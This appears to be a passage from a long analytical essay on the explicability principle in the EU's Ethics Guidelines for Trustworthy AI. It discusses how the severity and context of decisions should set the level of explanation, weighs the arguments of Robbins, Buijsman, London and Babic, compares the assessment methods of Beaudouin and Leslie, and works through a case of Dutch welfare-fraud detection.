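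### Every system or only black boxes

The sentence could apply to all AI systems or only to those that nobody can explain. If it covers all systems, the lender with the scorecard might give refused applicants no reasons, even though it has them, when its loans are very small, say €50 for a month. If it covers only black boxes, that lender has to explain every refusal it can, and the sentence determines how much auditing and documentation must replace an explanation where none is available.

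Gasparotti and Hoffmann chose the broad reading. In their paraphrase, decisions should be "as explainable as possible, depending on the context" and on how severe the consequences of a wrong decision are. This merges two qualifications that are separate in the original, where "to the extent possible" limits the requirement to what an organisation can do and the context sentence limits it to what people need. The merged wording suggests that "as possible" becomes less demanding when little is at stake.

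The grammar of the 2019 text favours the narrow reading, because the sentence refers to the consequences if "that output" is wrong, and the outputs mentioned just before it are the ones that nobody can explain. However, the subject of the sentence is the degree of explicability in general, and footnote 33 does not restrict the shop or the parole system to black boxes. Both points support the broad reading. The 2020 version drops "that" and covers inaccurate output of any kind. This makes the broad reading the better one for ALTAI, and it is weak evidence that the experts meant the same in 2019, though they may only have been tidying the wording.

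The broad reading is more practical. Few people want to know why a shop showed them a particular pair of shoes, and requiring an explanation for every recommendation would be absurd. But the broad reading weakens the principle for the borrower who was refused the €50 loan, even though the lender could easily explain the refusal in one line. Severity is a reasonable guide to how much effort an explanation deserves, but it seems a bad reason to withhold one that already exists.

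### Ten million shoppers and one prisoner

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI mention how severe an error's consequences are, but not how likely the error is, how many people it affects or whether it can be undone.

Footnote 33 makes sense only if severity means how badly an error hurts each person it affects, without adding up small losses across many people. Suppose a shop's system makes a useless suggestion to each of ten million customers, and each loses 30 seconds. Together they lose about nine and a half years. That is nearly five times the loss from a parole system's mistake that keeps one prisoner in prison two years too long. Yet hardly anyone would say that the shop owes more explanation, and the footnote implies that it owes less.

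That meaning works less well when the small losses are not quite trivial. Suppose a fault in the shop's system leads each of the ten million customers to buy a product that costs €5 more than the one that would have suited them best. No single customer has lost enough to want half a page of reasons, but together they have spent €50 million too much. Somebody should be able to find out why, and an audit would do this far better than ten million individual explanations. Since explicability includes auditability, the number of people affected could determine how thoroughly outsiders can examine a system, while the severity for each person could determine what explanation that person receives. The experts did not propose this division, but the word "context" allows it.

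The European Commission did consider the number of people affected in its White Paper on AI. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* reports that the Commission stressed that a hidden bias or a wrong assumption has a large systemic effect because of the potential scale of AI systems. The paper gives the example of a system that decides tens of thousands of university admissions, whereas a biased admissions officer affects only the applications he or she handles. The 2018 draft of the guidelines came closer to this point than the final version, because it listed the impact on communities and society among the relevant factors.

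Another problem is that the context sentence leaves out the probability of error. Suppose two parole systems each assess 1,000 prisoners a year. The first wrongly keeps 100 of them in prison for two years each, and the second wrongly keeps one for two years. A risk analyst would multiply the number of errors by the harm of each and get 200 needless years in prison for the first system and two for the second. Under the context sentence, however, both systems need the same degree of explicability because the consequences of a wrong output are equally severe.

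There are reasons not to let an organisation explain less because its system has a low error rate. Even if a system makes fewer errors, a prisoner needs reasons for its decision to find out whether it got his case wrong. Error rates are also hard to establish, because a prisoner who is kept inside never gets the chance to show that he would have stayed out of trouble, just as a refused borrower never gets the chance to repay.

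Whether anyone can undo an error affects when an explanation is useful. If a parole board will hear a case again in six months, reasons help the prisoner prepare, and a mistake may keep him in prison for six more months instead of two more years. If a system recommends an irreversible operation, the surgeon needs the reasons beforehand, because they are of little use to the patient afterwards.

The sentence also ties the needed degree only to the consequences of wrong outputs. A prisoner whom the system correctly rates as dangerous also stays in prison. He may have nothing to contest, but he has an interest in learning what he would have to change before the next hearing, which a counterfactual explanation could show.

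### How researchers have used the wording

Some writers turn the experts' principle, which allows for degrees, into a uniform requirement. *Towards algorithm auditing* repeats the guidelines' wording almost exactly, including "to the extent possible", but in the next paragraph concludes that decisions should "be easily explainable" to the people affected. The paper adds the word "easily", which would be hard to satisfy with any large neural network. An auditor who followed the paper would apply much the same standard to an AI system in a shop as to one in a prison.

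The risk scale in *Explainability in AI Policies* keeps the grading and is strictest at the top. This supports requiring interpretable models wherever errors are grave only if one also shows that a black box with a post-hoc explanation is not good enough. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* supplies that premise for cases where the organisation giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, such as a lender and a refused applicant. It argues that an explanation can support trust or a challenge only if it is true, and that post-hoc methods cannot guarantee this when interests conflict. Someone who accepts both this premise and the context sentence has a reasonable argument for interpretable models in serious cases, but the premise comes from outside the guidelines.

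*Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (2021) instead emphasises the concession, describing the principle as meaning, in particular, that organisations provide alternative measures such as traceability and auditability when an algorithm is a black box. On this reading, explicability permits black boxes on certain conditions, and the context sentence would only settle how strict those conditions are. But the paper also argues that giving everyone the same explanation cannot meet the guidelines, because an explanation has to respond to the person asking. A lender that sent every refused applicant the same paragraph about its network would fail by that standard, even if the loan were small.

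Engineers mainly complain that the experts' texts give them too little to work with. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) says that neither the guidelines nor ALTAI offers adequate guidance for developing or evaluating explainability, and notes that ALTAI has just two questions on it. The paper is right about ALTAI but a little unfair to the 2019 guidelines. It says they ask only whether people can understand the system's decisions and whether an explanation is available, which leaves out their question about the simplest and most interpretable model.

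The scoresheet by Winikoff and colleagues is an example of a more definite set of questions. One question is how reliable the explanations are and what the developers have done to keep them reliable, because an invented explanation can mislead and may be worse than none. Another is whether an explanation indicates how far it generalises. For instance, salary may be the key factor in a loan decision only if other details of the application are within a certain range. The scoresheet lets people record precisely what a system can explain, but a lender would still have to work out how many of its criteria the system must meet when a loan is refused.

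## Whether serious consequences create a duty to explain

The case for explicability began in medical ethics, where many writers work with four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared these with 47 principles from six documents on AI ethics, including a declaration from Montreal and a British House of Lords committee report. They concluded that the four principles carried over well to AI but needed explicability as a fifth. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), Floridi and Cowls expressed the new principle as two questions: how a system works, and who is responsible for the way it works.

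Explicability is meant to make the other four principles workable. A hospital can hardly tell whether a model that ranks patients does good or harm without some understanding of what the model does. Doctors cannot sensibly choose which decisions to leave to the model unless they know what it would do in their place. If the model disadvantages one group of patients, the hospital has to find out why before it can hold anyone to account.

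Some critics argue from this supporting role that explicability is not a principle. They reason that if an explanation matters only because it prevents harm or lets patients decide for themselves, the duty to explain already follows from the older principles. Defenders reply that a principle can sit between abstract moral theory and daily practice. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about why harm matters, but both can accept that a doctor should not rely on a tool she knows nobody understands.

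Explicability is a means to other ends, which weakens the argument that serious consequences alone require an explanation. If a blood test will confirm a patient's diagnosis within the hour, the patient may gain nothing from an account of how a model reached it, even if the disease is deadly. Serious consequences make it more important to get a decision right, but whether an explanation helps with that depends on the case.

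### From a grave error to a duty to explain

The context sentence ties explicability to severity without arguing for the link. The guidelines' remarks on contesting decisions nevertheless suggest an argument:

1. If a wrong decision would have severe consequences, the person it affects must be able to contest it.
2. Nobody can properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.
3. So whoever makes a decision with severe consequences must be able to give the reasons for it.

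To reach a conclusion about AI, the argument needs a further premise that someone must be able to explain a system's output when that output settles the decision.

The claim that people must be able to contest grave decisions is plausible for parole, credit and insurance, where someone can still reverse the decision, but less plausible in an emergency. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) describes a system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a cardiac arrest. According to the figures he cites, it was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. A patient whose heart has stopped needs an ambulance, and being able to contest the decision would not help them. Robbins concludes that people should judge this system by its accuracy, and that a duty to explain would prevent its use.

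He also claims that the system cannot cause harm, since operators would have missed the same cases without it. This goes too far because, as he concedes in a footnote, operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the system reports one. But the example still refutes a rule that bans black boxes wherever errors are serious. The guidelines contain no such rule. They accept audits and openness about a system's capabilities when nobody can explain its outputs.

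Only some challenges to a decision require knowing the reasons for it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, distinguishes objections to the data behind a decision from objections to the reasoning. A loan applicant who finds a mistake in her file can contest a refusal without knowing how the lender reasoned, but an applicant who accepts every fact in the file needs to know the reasoning to contest it.

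Buijsman discusses a possible way around this, in which people suggest a different rule for deciding cases like theirs and the organisation has to show that its own rule works better overall. But with a black box, nobody knows exactly where the line between acceptance and refusal runs, so it is hard to say how the proposed rule differs. Even if the new rule gives the applicant her loan, the lender does not learn what the old one got wrong.

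A fresh hearing is simpler. If a loan officer decides the application again without looking at the network's estimate, the officer can correct bad reasoning even if nobody has identified it, and can then give reasons for the new decision. Contesting a decision therefore requires someone to give reasons at some point, though they need not explain the original output. The lender still has a duty to give reasons for its decision, but that duty makes a much weaker case for requiring the system itself to be explainable.

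### Explaining the decision or the system

Robbins thinks the demand for explanation is misdirected because it applies to the system rather than the decision. He compares AI to his daughter, whom he expects to explain herself when she hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts dancing. It would be odd to require children in general to be explicable. In the same way, an applicant who is refused a loan is owed reasons because the refusal can harm her, whether it came from a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network.

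This makes Robbins more permissive than the guidelines about using black boxes for low-stakes tasks, but he is stricter about serious ones. He concludes that machine learning, by which he mainly means deep neural networks, should not make any decision that requires an explanation. He would therefore forbid the lender to use a network to refuse people, whereas the guidelines would allow it with suitable substitutes for an explanation.

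He objects that a principle for all AI would prohibit low-stakes systems nobody needs to worry about, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and fraud detectors that block a bank card until the customer confirms a purchase. This was a fair objection to the draft guidelines of December 2018, which he names, because they did not vary the requirement for explicability with the stakes. It does not apply to the final text, which had been public for two months when the journal received his paper.

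A related objection does apply to the final wording. Robbins argues that once a principle specifies which decisions need explaining, it no longer has anything to do with AI. The context sentence is about the consequences of a wrong output, and a wrongly refused loan does as much harm when a human refuses it. But there is still a reason to address AI in particular. People can ask a loan officer why she refused them, and she will usually have an answer of some kind. If a lender replaces her with a network, it may make thousands of refusals that nobody can explain. A principle for AI can keep an existing duty to explain from lapsing in this way.

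Robbins also differs from the guidelines on who should receive the explanation. He thinks its purpose is control, so it should go to the person who uses the system and can overrule it. He writes that a loan applicant who learns that her debts were too high relative to her income cannot judge whether they were high enough to justify a refusal. Even if he is right, she can check whether the lender has the right figure for her debts. Robbins accepts in another footnote that the people affected should sometimes get an explanation for other purposes, such as contesting an incorrect decision. The guidelines give this same purpose, and his argument about control is not an objection to it.

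### The catch

Robbins's best-known objection is modelled on the dilemma in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. An explanation is useful only to someone who can tell good reasons from bad ones. A loan officer reviewing a network's decisions has to recognise that being short and living in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood are unacceptable grounds for turning an applicant down, and that having little debt relative to savings is a proper ground for approving her. But a lender that already knows which grounds are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

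Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that people can often judge reasons that they could not have turned into rules. Most of us can tell whether someone drives well and for the right reasons, but nobody can write down a full description of how to drive. Engineers turned to machine learning because such rules are so hard to state. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, add that someone may know every acceptable consideration without knowing how much each should count. A law school might decide to consider only college grades and an admission test, and still need an algorithm to find the combination that best predicts talent.

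The law school example supports using machine learning but gives little support to black boxes. With only two considerations, an algorithm can learn the weights and print them as a short formula for applicants to check. Buijsman's reply is a stronger defence of black boxes because it also covers tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where nobody can list the relevant features in advance. Lending is closer to the law school example. A lender could probably name most of the considerations it would be willing to defend to a customer, so it should have a reason for preferring a neural network to a scorecard with learned weights. The catch supports the question in the guidelines' pilot checklist about whether a team tried the simplest and most interpretable model, but it does not show that explanations are useless.

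Robbins accepts that an explanation might reveal a consideration nobody had thought of, such as a link between a particular eye colour and a disease. Researchers could test the link and, if it held, build it into an ordinary program or teach it to doctors. The explanation would be valuable to science, but it could not justify the original patient's diagnosis while the link was still untested.

### Outputs that someone can check

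Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, asks whether anyone can verify a model's output rather than how grave the decision is. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right. If a model makes a strange move in chess, a win will show that the move was good. But nobody can verify that a model chose the best candidate for a job, because even if she turns out to be excellent, one of the people the company rejected might have been better.

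Robbins argues that an explanation adds nothing of ethical value when someone can check the output, though researchers may still learn from it. When nobody can check the output, users would need an explanation to endorse or reject it, but he thinks post-hoc methods cannot give them a reliable one. He compares assessing such an explanation to judging a translation from German without knowing German, since nobody can read the original patterns in the network to see whether the explanation renders them correctly. He advises avoiding black boxes wherever interpretability is required. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* disputes such a sweeping verdict, arguing that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI.

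The mole example supports Robbins less than it seems to. The doctor orders a biopsy if the model reports cancer. If it wrongly classifies a melanoma as harmless, the patient may go home without a biopsy, and nobody checks the output until the tumour has grown. Robbins mentions in his 2019 paper that a model of this kind performed poorly on dark skin, so missed cancers may be far more common in some groups than in others. Even though the model's outputs can be verified in principle, missed cancers can go unchecked in practice. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse.

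Even so, the distinction takes into account whether anyone can catch an error in time, which the context sentence does not mention. A model that sends patients for a cheap and reliable test needs less explaining than one that ranks prisoners for parole, although a mistake by either can ruin a life. The distinction would guide organisations better than severity alone, provided they consider missed cases as well as false alarms.

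### Proven accuracy in place of reasons

Doctors often rely on treatments that nobody can explain. The philosopher Alex John London, whose argument Buijsman sets out and criticises, observes that they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also relied on plausible theories that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because removing more tissue seemed certain to make recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed that it did not. London concludes that hospitals should choose models by their tested performance. If they choose a less accurate model because they can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.

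Others have generalised the argument. Buijsman reports that Durán and Jongsma think doctors are justified in trusting a system if a reliable process produces its results, and that they set a fairly high standard for reliability. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a technical test and still fail this standard, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality. Krishnan argues that even discrimination can be detected without explanations, by comparing a system's outcomes for different groups.

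Buijsman objected in 2023 that the comparison between drugs and models fails because a drug is a treatment, while a model helps to make decisions. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but she can say that she prescribed it because it helped similar patients in trials. This objection is only half convincing, since a doctor could also defend her use of a model by citing its record.

The better objection is that a model's record can justify relying on it in general without justifying its result for a particular person. Trial results for lithium apply to everyone with the condition, whereas a diagnostic model sorts patients into different groups, and a patient may want to dispute how she was sorted. If she asks why she is in the low-risk group when her sister, with similar symptoms, is in the high-risk group, the model's overall accuracy does not explain the difference.

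London also compares black boxes with doctors, whose own judgement is often opaque. One answer is that colleagues can usually reconstruct much of a doctor's reasoning from her training, her professional norms and her hospital's habits, even if she cannot explain it herself. A network has not absorbed professional norms in this way. The contrast is not absolute, because people chose the network's training data and objective, and others can examine those choices. But the contrast does mean that holding AI to a higher standard than doctors need not be a double standard.

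London's argument is also hard to apply to lending. It depends on careful testing, and a lender cannot check whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Patients and doctors both want a correct diagnosis, but a lender sets its cut-off to protect its own money. Even if it accurately estimated an applicant's chance of default at 31%, that would not show that 20% is a fair cut-off.

London's argument is only a limited objection to the guidelines. London opposes a blanket preference for models that people can understand, and the guidelines allow a team to choose a more accurate black box if it documents the trade-off. They differ when an explanation is possible but would reduce accuracy. London would favour accuracy in areas such as medicine, where the underlying causes are poorly understood, while the guidelines leave the choice to the organisation and hold it accountable.

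### When a more accurate system leads to worse decisions

In 2026 Buijsman challenged the appeal to accuracy, arguing that in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and that these decisions can be less accurate than the model. In one experiment he cites, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews and could revise their answers after seeing the output of a system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% of a group without the system, because they kept their own answer 72% of the time when they disagreed with the system.

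People can also trust a system too much. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests they did worse because they made less effort.

These results undermine the assumption that an accurate model leads to good outcomes. They do not show that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman admits that in most studies the usual post-hoc explanations brought little or no improvement. He suggests that these methods failed to explain the system, since participants also became no better at predicting what it would do. This is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to test, because any explanation that does not help might not count as a real one. The positive evidence comes from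 a handful of studies. In a few, explanations designed for the task made the system easier to check and reduced overreliance. In another, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and continued to do so after its answers got worse.

Buijsman concedes that if a black box leads to better final decisions despite all this, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. He therefore also draws on philosophers who think good outcomes are not enough. They argue that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests and to plan their lives, and that those who hold power over others must be able to account for how they use it. On this view, a refused applicant has grounds for complaint even if the network was right about her, because she had no way to take part in a decision about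 her own life. If that is correct, severity matters even when errors are rare, and the context sentence is too narrow because it mentions only the consequences of a wrong output.

Buijsman thinks high-stakes decisions can still involve black boxes. Someone must be able to explain the final decision, but an organisation can arrange its work so that the black box does not determine the part that needs explaining. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee assesses all other claims without any help from AI. Nobody needs an explanation for a payment, and every refusal comes from a person who can explain it.

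A lender could do much the same by letting its network approve loans and leaving possible refusals to an officer who does not see the estimate. The separation would be imperfect, because an officer who knows that the network has already approved the easy cases may be suspicious of the rest. Those remaining applicants will also wait longer, and nobody will be able to tell them why. The arrangement saves less money if the network approves few people. Still, it addresses the argument about contesting decisions better than audits and records do, and the guidelines' wording permits it.

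### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues would ask for a justification instead of an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that the act was right. In one of their examples, a man gives blood to find out whether he has an infectious disease, because that is easier than going to his doctor. This motive explains his donation but does not justify it, since a test at the doctor's would have put no patients at risk. They argue that explaining a model's output is an attempt to find motivating reasons, which current methods cannot find in a black box. People can still give normative reasons for the decision.

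They take an appeals court as their model. Its judges ask whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound, not what really moved her, which she may not know herself. Likewise, a patient called Tom who is low on the waiting list for a kidney should hear why his place is right. The explanation would cover how urgently he and the others need a transplant, how likely each operation is to succeed, and which considerations, such as race, must never count. Humans would have to work this out, because the authors doubt that a machine can or should settle which values take priority.

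One argument that understanding does not create trust rests on an imagined program for allocating organs. The program is simple and transparent, but it lowers a patient's chances of receiving an organ if they drive a red sports car. Patients who understood it would trust it less. This is true, but the example also shows why understanding matters, because nobody would find the sports car rule in a black box without thinking to test for it.

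The comparison with an appeals court has a weakness, because the trial judge wrote an opinion but the network gave no reasons for its decision. Someone at the hospital or bank has to write the justification afterwards, and may write a good one for a decision the network reached on bad grounds. Suppose the network rejects a woman's application because of her postcode, but her file also shows a missed payment that would have justified a refusal. Babic and colleagues could call the refusal justified, but Robbins, whose proposal they see themselves as carrying out, would not be satisfied. In his example, an algorithm labels a man dangerous because of his race, and the man happens to be dangerous. Although the label is correct, a judge should still know the basis for it.

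Babic and colleagues' partial answer is to look at the pattern of decisions as well as the single case. If the network often refuses people from one neighbourhood who have clean records, missed payments cannot justify those refusals. They describe a waiting list on which 50 older white patients in poor health are all placed ahead of 50 young Black patients in good health, and find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place at number 57. But seeing a pattern requires many cases to compare, and the woman with the missed payment has only her own.

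The paper's position on when an organisation owes people a justification is close to the context sentence but more specific. Organisations owe none for the individual predictions of high-frequency trading systems. People have a right to one when a decision allocates scarce resources, such as medical care, or has very severe consequences. In cases between these, people could apply for a justification but would not receive one automatically. Some of the paper's reasons for requiring justification do not depend on the risk of error. Having to justify a decision exposes those in power to scrutiny and makes society reflect on the rule it is applying. It also shows respect to someone denied treatment, even if the decision was correct.

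A justification of this kind might count as the "suitable explanation" that the guidelines let people demand, since they don't define "suitable". It would fit less well with their request that decisions be explainable, as far as possible, to the people affected. A lender that uses a scorecard can tell the woman why it refused her and why that reason was fair. If it uses a neural network, it can give her only a reason that would justify the refusal, and she has to trust that this reason played a part in the decision.

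## Methods for deciding how much explanation a context needs

The guidelines say that the need for explanation depends on context, but an organisation still has to work out what its own context requires. The most detailed procedure is in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, which Valérie Beaudouin and eight colleagues at Télécom Paris wrote in March 2020, drawing on computer science, law and economics. They interpret the guidelines as describing a sliding scale. A team using their method describes the context, identifies the technically possible explanations, and chooses those with the greatest net benefit to society.

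### Four factors and seven costs

Beaudouin and colleagues divide context into audience, impact, regulation and operations. Audience covers who receives the explanation, how much they know and how much time they have. If a semi-autonomous car fails to detect a cyclist, the driver needs to know immediately that she must intervene, while engineers investigating a crash need a full record of how the car reached its decision.

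Impact covers the harm a system could do and how an explanation might help, which the Guidelines' sentence on context leaves out. Regulation covers the laws and fundamental rights involved. For example, governments generally have to give reasons for their decisions, but a grocer doesn't have to explain why it stopped selling a brand of crisps. Operations covers the organisation's own need for explanations, such as to obtain a safety certificate or win users' trust.

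These factors can call for different amounts of explanation. An expert radiologist may notice when a support tool is likely to go wrong and so need less explanation from it, even though a missed tumour could be fatal.

The team then looks at the technical options. It can explain how the system works as a whole or explain a single decision. An explanation of a single decision should answer at least one of three questions: which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently. Post-hoc methods can answer these questions, though Beaudouin and colleagues call the answers an educated guess about the model. The alternative is to build the system to be explainable, for instance by letting rules written by experts limit its outputs. Sometimes the law narrows the choice. French authorities must disclose, on request,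 the parameters behind an individual decision and how they were weighted, so they can hardly use a neural network without a robust way of explaining it.

Finally, the team weighs benefits against costs, of which there are seven kinds:

- designing the explanation, which may differ for each application and country
- losing accuracy
- creating and storing a log of every decision, which can also conflict with privacy law
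- exposing trade secrets
- undermining other policies, as when fraudsters learn how to avoid detection
- losing the freedom to decide differently later, because a reason given once commits the organisation to applying it again
- slowing down innovation

Where the team has no figures, it can rate each item as low, medium or high. Requiring explainability can have major drawbacks even when the stakes are high. Beaudouin and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money transfers, and the need for explainability is one reason banks have not introduced better detection systems.

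The method tends to result in too little explanation. It gives teams a list of costs but leaves them to define the benefits case by case, so they may overlook some. It also treats lost flexibility purely as a cost, although a person who depends on a public office benefits if the office has to treat the next similar case the same way.

### A preference for the simpler model

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) is guidance for British public bodies from the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. Under its method, a team starts with the type of application, since a model that sorts patients in an emergency department needs more care than one that sorts licence applications. The team then finds out what standards of explanation the sector already has and what the public expects. If the new system would replace an older algorithm,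 the team also assesses the old one's performance and interpretability.

The team should then use an interpretable model where possible, such as a decision tree or an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. Leslie accepts that recognising images or speech will usually require a black-box model. In any field, a team should use such a model only if it has thought through the risks and has tools that can explain the outputs well enough for that field. It should also plan how to deliver explanations to staff and to the people affected.

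The two methods differ most when an explanation is expensive. Beaudouin and colleagues treat the expense as a reason to explain less. Leslie compares the cost of a complex system, including the extra work of explaining it, with the cost of a simpler one, so the expense becomes a reason to choose the simpler model. A bank looking for criminal transfers could therefore justify an opaque model under Beaudouin and colleagues' method by the money it intercepts, but under Leslie's it would first have to try a model its staff can understand.

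Leslie also compares the new system with the older one, which the French method does not do. This comparison protects people from losing reasons they used to receive, but it sets a low standard wherever the older system was just as opaque.

### Standards and scores

A technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2025) has since given teams a shared vocabulary. It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, and it deals separately with the objectives of users, developers, auditors and the people a system affects. It also lists properties of a need for explanation, such as the audience's expertise and how complete and deep the explanation must be. The specification describes methods and guides the choice between them, but it does not prescribe levels of explanation, which some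 financial supervisors have tried to do.

Under the final draft of the ISO/IEC specification, an explanation can give either a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, or a justification, which need not have played any part in it. Babic and colleagues ask for justifications of this kind. A team that uses the specification should say which of the two it is offering.

European standards are still in draft. The first part of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging and went out for comment in May. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the part on human oversight, which was open for comment until 7 October. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the part on transparency is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to settle how much explanation a welfare office owes a claimant.

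*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) offers a more direct test. It counts a model as explainable if there is an explanation that is accurate, that its audience can understand and that fulfils its purpose.

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten post-hoc explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness to the model, robustness and brevity. They weighted each property by how firmly they thought the EU's AI Act requires it: 1 if mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if partly required. SHAP, which splits a model's output into a contribution from each input, ranked first for explanations to affected people. It scored 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, an average of 0.80. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, came second with 0.68. Changing the weights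 by up to 0.2 did not alter the ranking.

These scores are expert judgements. Sovrano and colleagues started from estimates by ChatGPT and revised them all using the literature, but they did not test any system in use. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. Averaging also hides failures. Anchors received the lowest possible mark for stability, which the researchers class as mandatory, and still came second because its rules are short. A claimant who asked twice might get two different reasons. The comparison also left out interpretable models that make the predictions themselves, so it does not show whether a scorecard would do better than any of the ten methods.

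SHAP's top mark for faithfulness is doubtful too. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that nobody can learn anything definite from current post-hoc explanations of single decisions unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that providers supply this information on a card. In their loan example, which uses old German data, a refused applicant learns from the card that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would get her the loan, and that she would still get it if she saved more but might not if she changed jobs. They have not yet tested whether such cards prevent misunderstandings.

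Asking users how much explanation they want has not produced a clear answer either. In a survey reported in *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the median rating for the need for context-related explanations was 4, which the paper calls slightly positive, but some respondents gave a 1.

### Flagging welfare claims for investigation

The Netherlands has tried several models for detecting welfare fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind one of them, SyRI, violated the right to privacy. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, the court found that people could not challenge the system's risk reports without an explanation, and that the court itself could not rule out discrimination. However, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021) that the judgment contains little about fraud detection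 in general.

Amsterdam then tried an interpretable model called Smart Check. In the Dutch algorithm register, the city describes it as support for caseworkers, who could see which data had led to a flag. The city planned a pilot from April to July 2023. A flag did not mean a refusal, but Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, notes that investigators could then ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes.

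The harm from a wrong flag therefore depends on what the staff do next. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a milder use, in which American officials check food-assistance cases for payment errors, starting with the riskiest. The model combines many decision trees and is hard to interpret, although it uses only a handful of inputs, such as income and household size. Under Leslie's guidance, the team would try an additive model first because there are so few inputs.

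Suppose a city uses a model to flag 500 of its 10,000 welfare claims each year and sends investigators to the claimants' homes. Four groups need to understand the model, for different reasons.

| | What they have to do | Documentation is enough for | An interpretable model is needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Correct mistakes and contest decisions | The model's purpose, the data it used, how to correct them, the legal basis of any decision | Which entries in her file led to the flag |
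| Caseworker | Decide whether a flag makes sense | Error rates and known weaknesses | What raised the score in this case |
| Auditor | Check for unfair patterns and reconstruct flags | Logs, model versions, results for each group | Tracing a pattern reliably to an input |
| Developer | Find and repair faults | Data sources, test results, earlier versions | Seeing directly how the model combines its inputs, though experiments can partly replace this |

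The caseworker has the strongest need for an interpretable model. Suppose the model flags a claimant whose income jumped because her former employer paid back wages. If the caseworker can see that the jump caused the flag, they can check the payslip and drop the matter. With a black box, the caseworker has to follow the flag or ignore it without knowing what to check.

Much of the explanation the claimant needs does not depend on the type of model. If the city stops her benefit, the reasons should come from the investigator's findings and the law. Even a perfectly readable model would not ensure that the city states those reasons fully and correctly. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) warns that explanations to applicants can sound plausible while leaving out the legal authority or misstating the conditions for a benefit.

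Amsterdam's experience shows how much auditors depend on records of a system's results. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city found bias in testing and revised the model, but some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot, and the city scrapped the system. Although the model was interpretable, detecting bias still required counting who was flagged. Auditors also want more formal detail than most other readers, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that this can conflict with users' wish for simplicity. That supports the guidelines' advice to fit each explanation to its recipient.

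Beaudouin and colleagues think the workings of a fraud detection model should stay secret so that criminals cannot get around it, and Leslie would also withhold details that help people game the system. This secrecy does not justify using a black box, because the city can show an interpretable model to caseworkers and auditors without publishing it, and it can give the claimant her reasons once the investigation is over.

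The two methods could still lead the city to different models. Suppose a black box finds 100 real irregularities among the 500 flagged claims and an additive model finds 90, each worth €5,000 to the city. The black box brings in €50,000 more a year. The additive model wrongly flags 410 households, but the city can give each a reason. Leaving aside other costs, Beaudouin and colleagues' method favours the additive model only if a reason is worth more than about €122 to each household. Leslie's method starts with the additive model. To choose the black box instead, the city would have to show that the ten extra cases justify the change and that other tools can explain the black box well enough.

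### When the deployer judges its own context

In this example, the city receives the €50,000 and also decides how much a reason is worth to a family facing a home visit. Beaudouin and colleagues recognise this problem, writing that customers and suppliers of AI often fail to account for harms to others and that regulation is needed to correct this. They also cite the British data protection authority's finding that cost and resources are the main reasons organisations give for not providing explanations.

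Outsiders can rarely check the deployer's judgement. Reporters found that a fraud-detection algorithm Rotterdam used was discriminatory. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) recounts that officials had sent them key information by accident. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Amsterdam released data on real applicants and several versions of its model only after a public records request.

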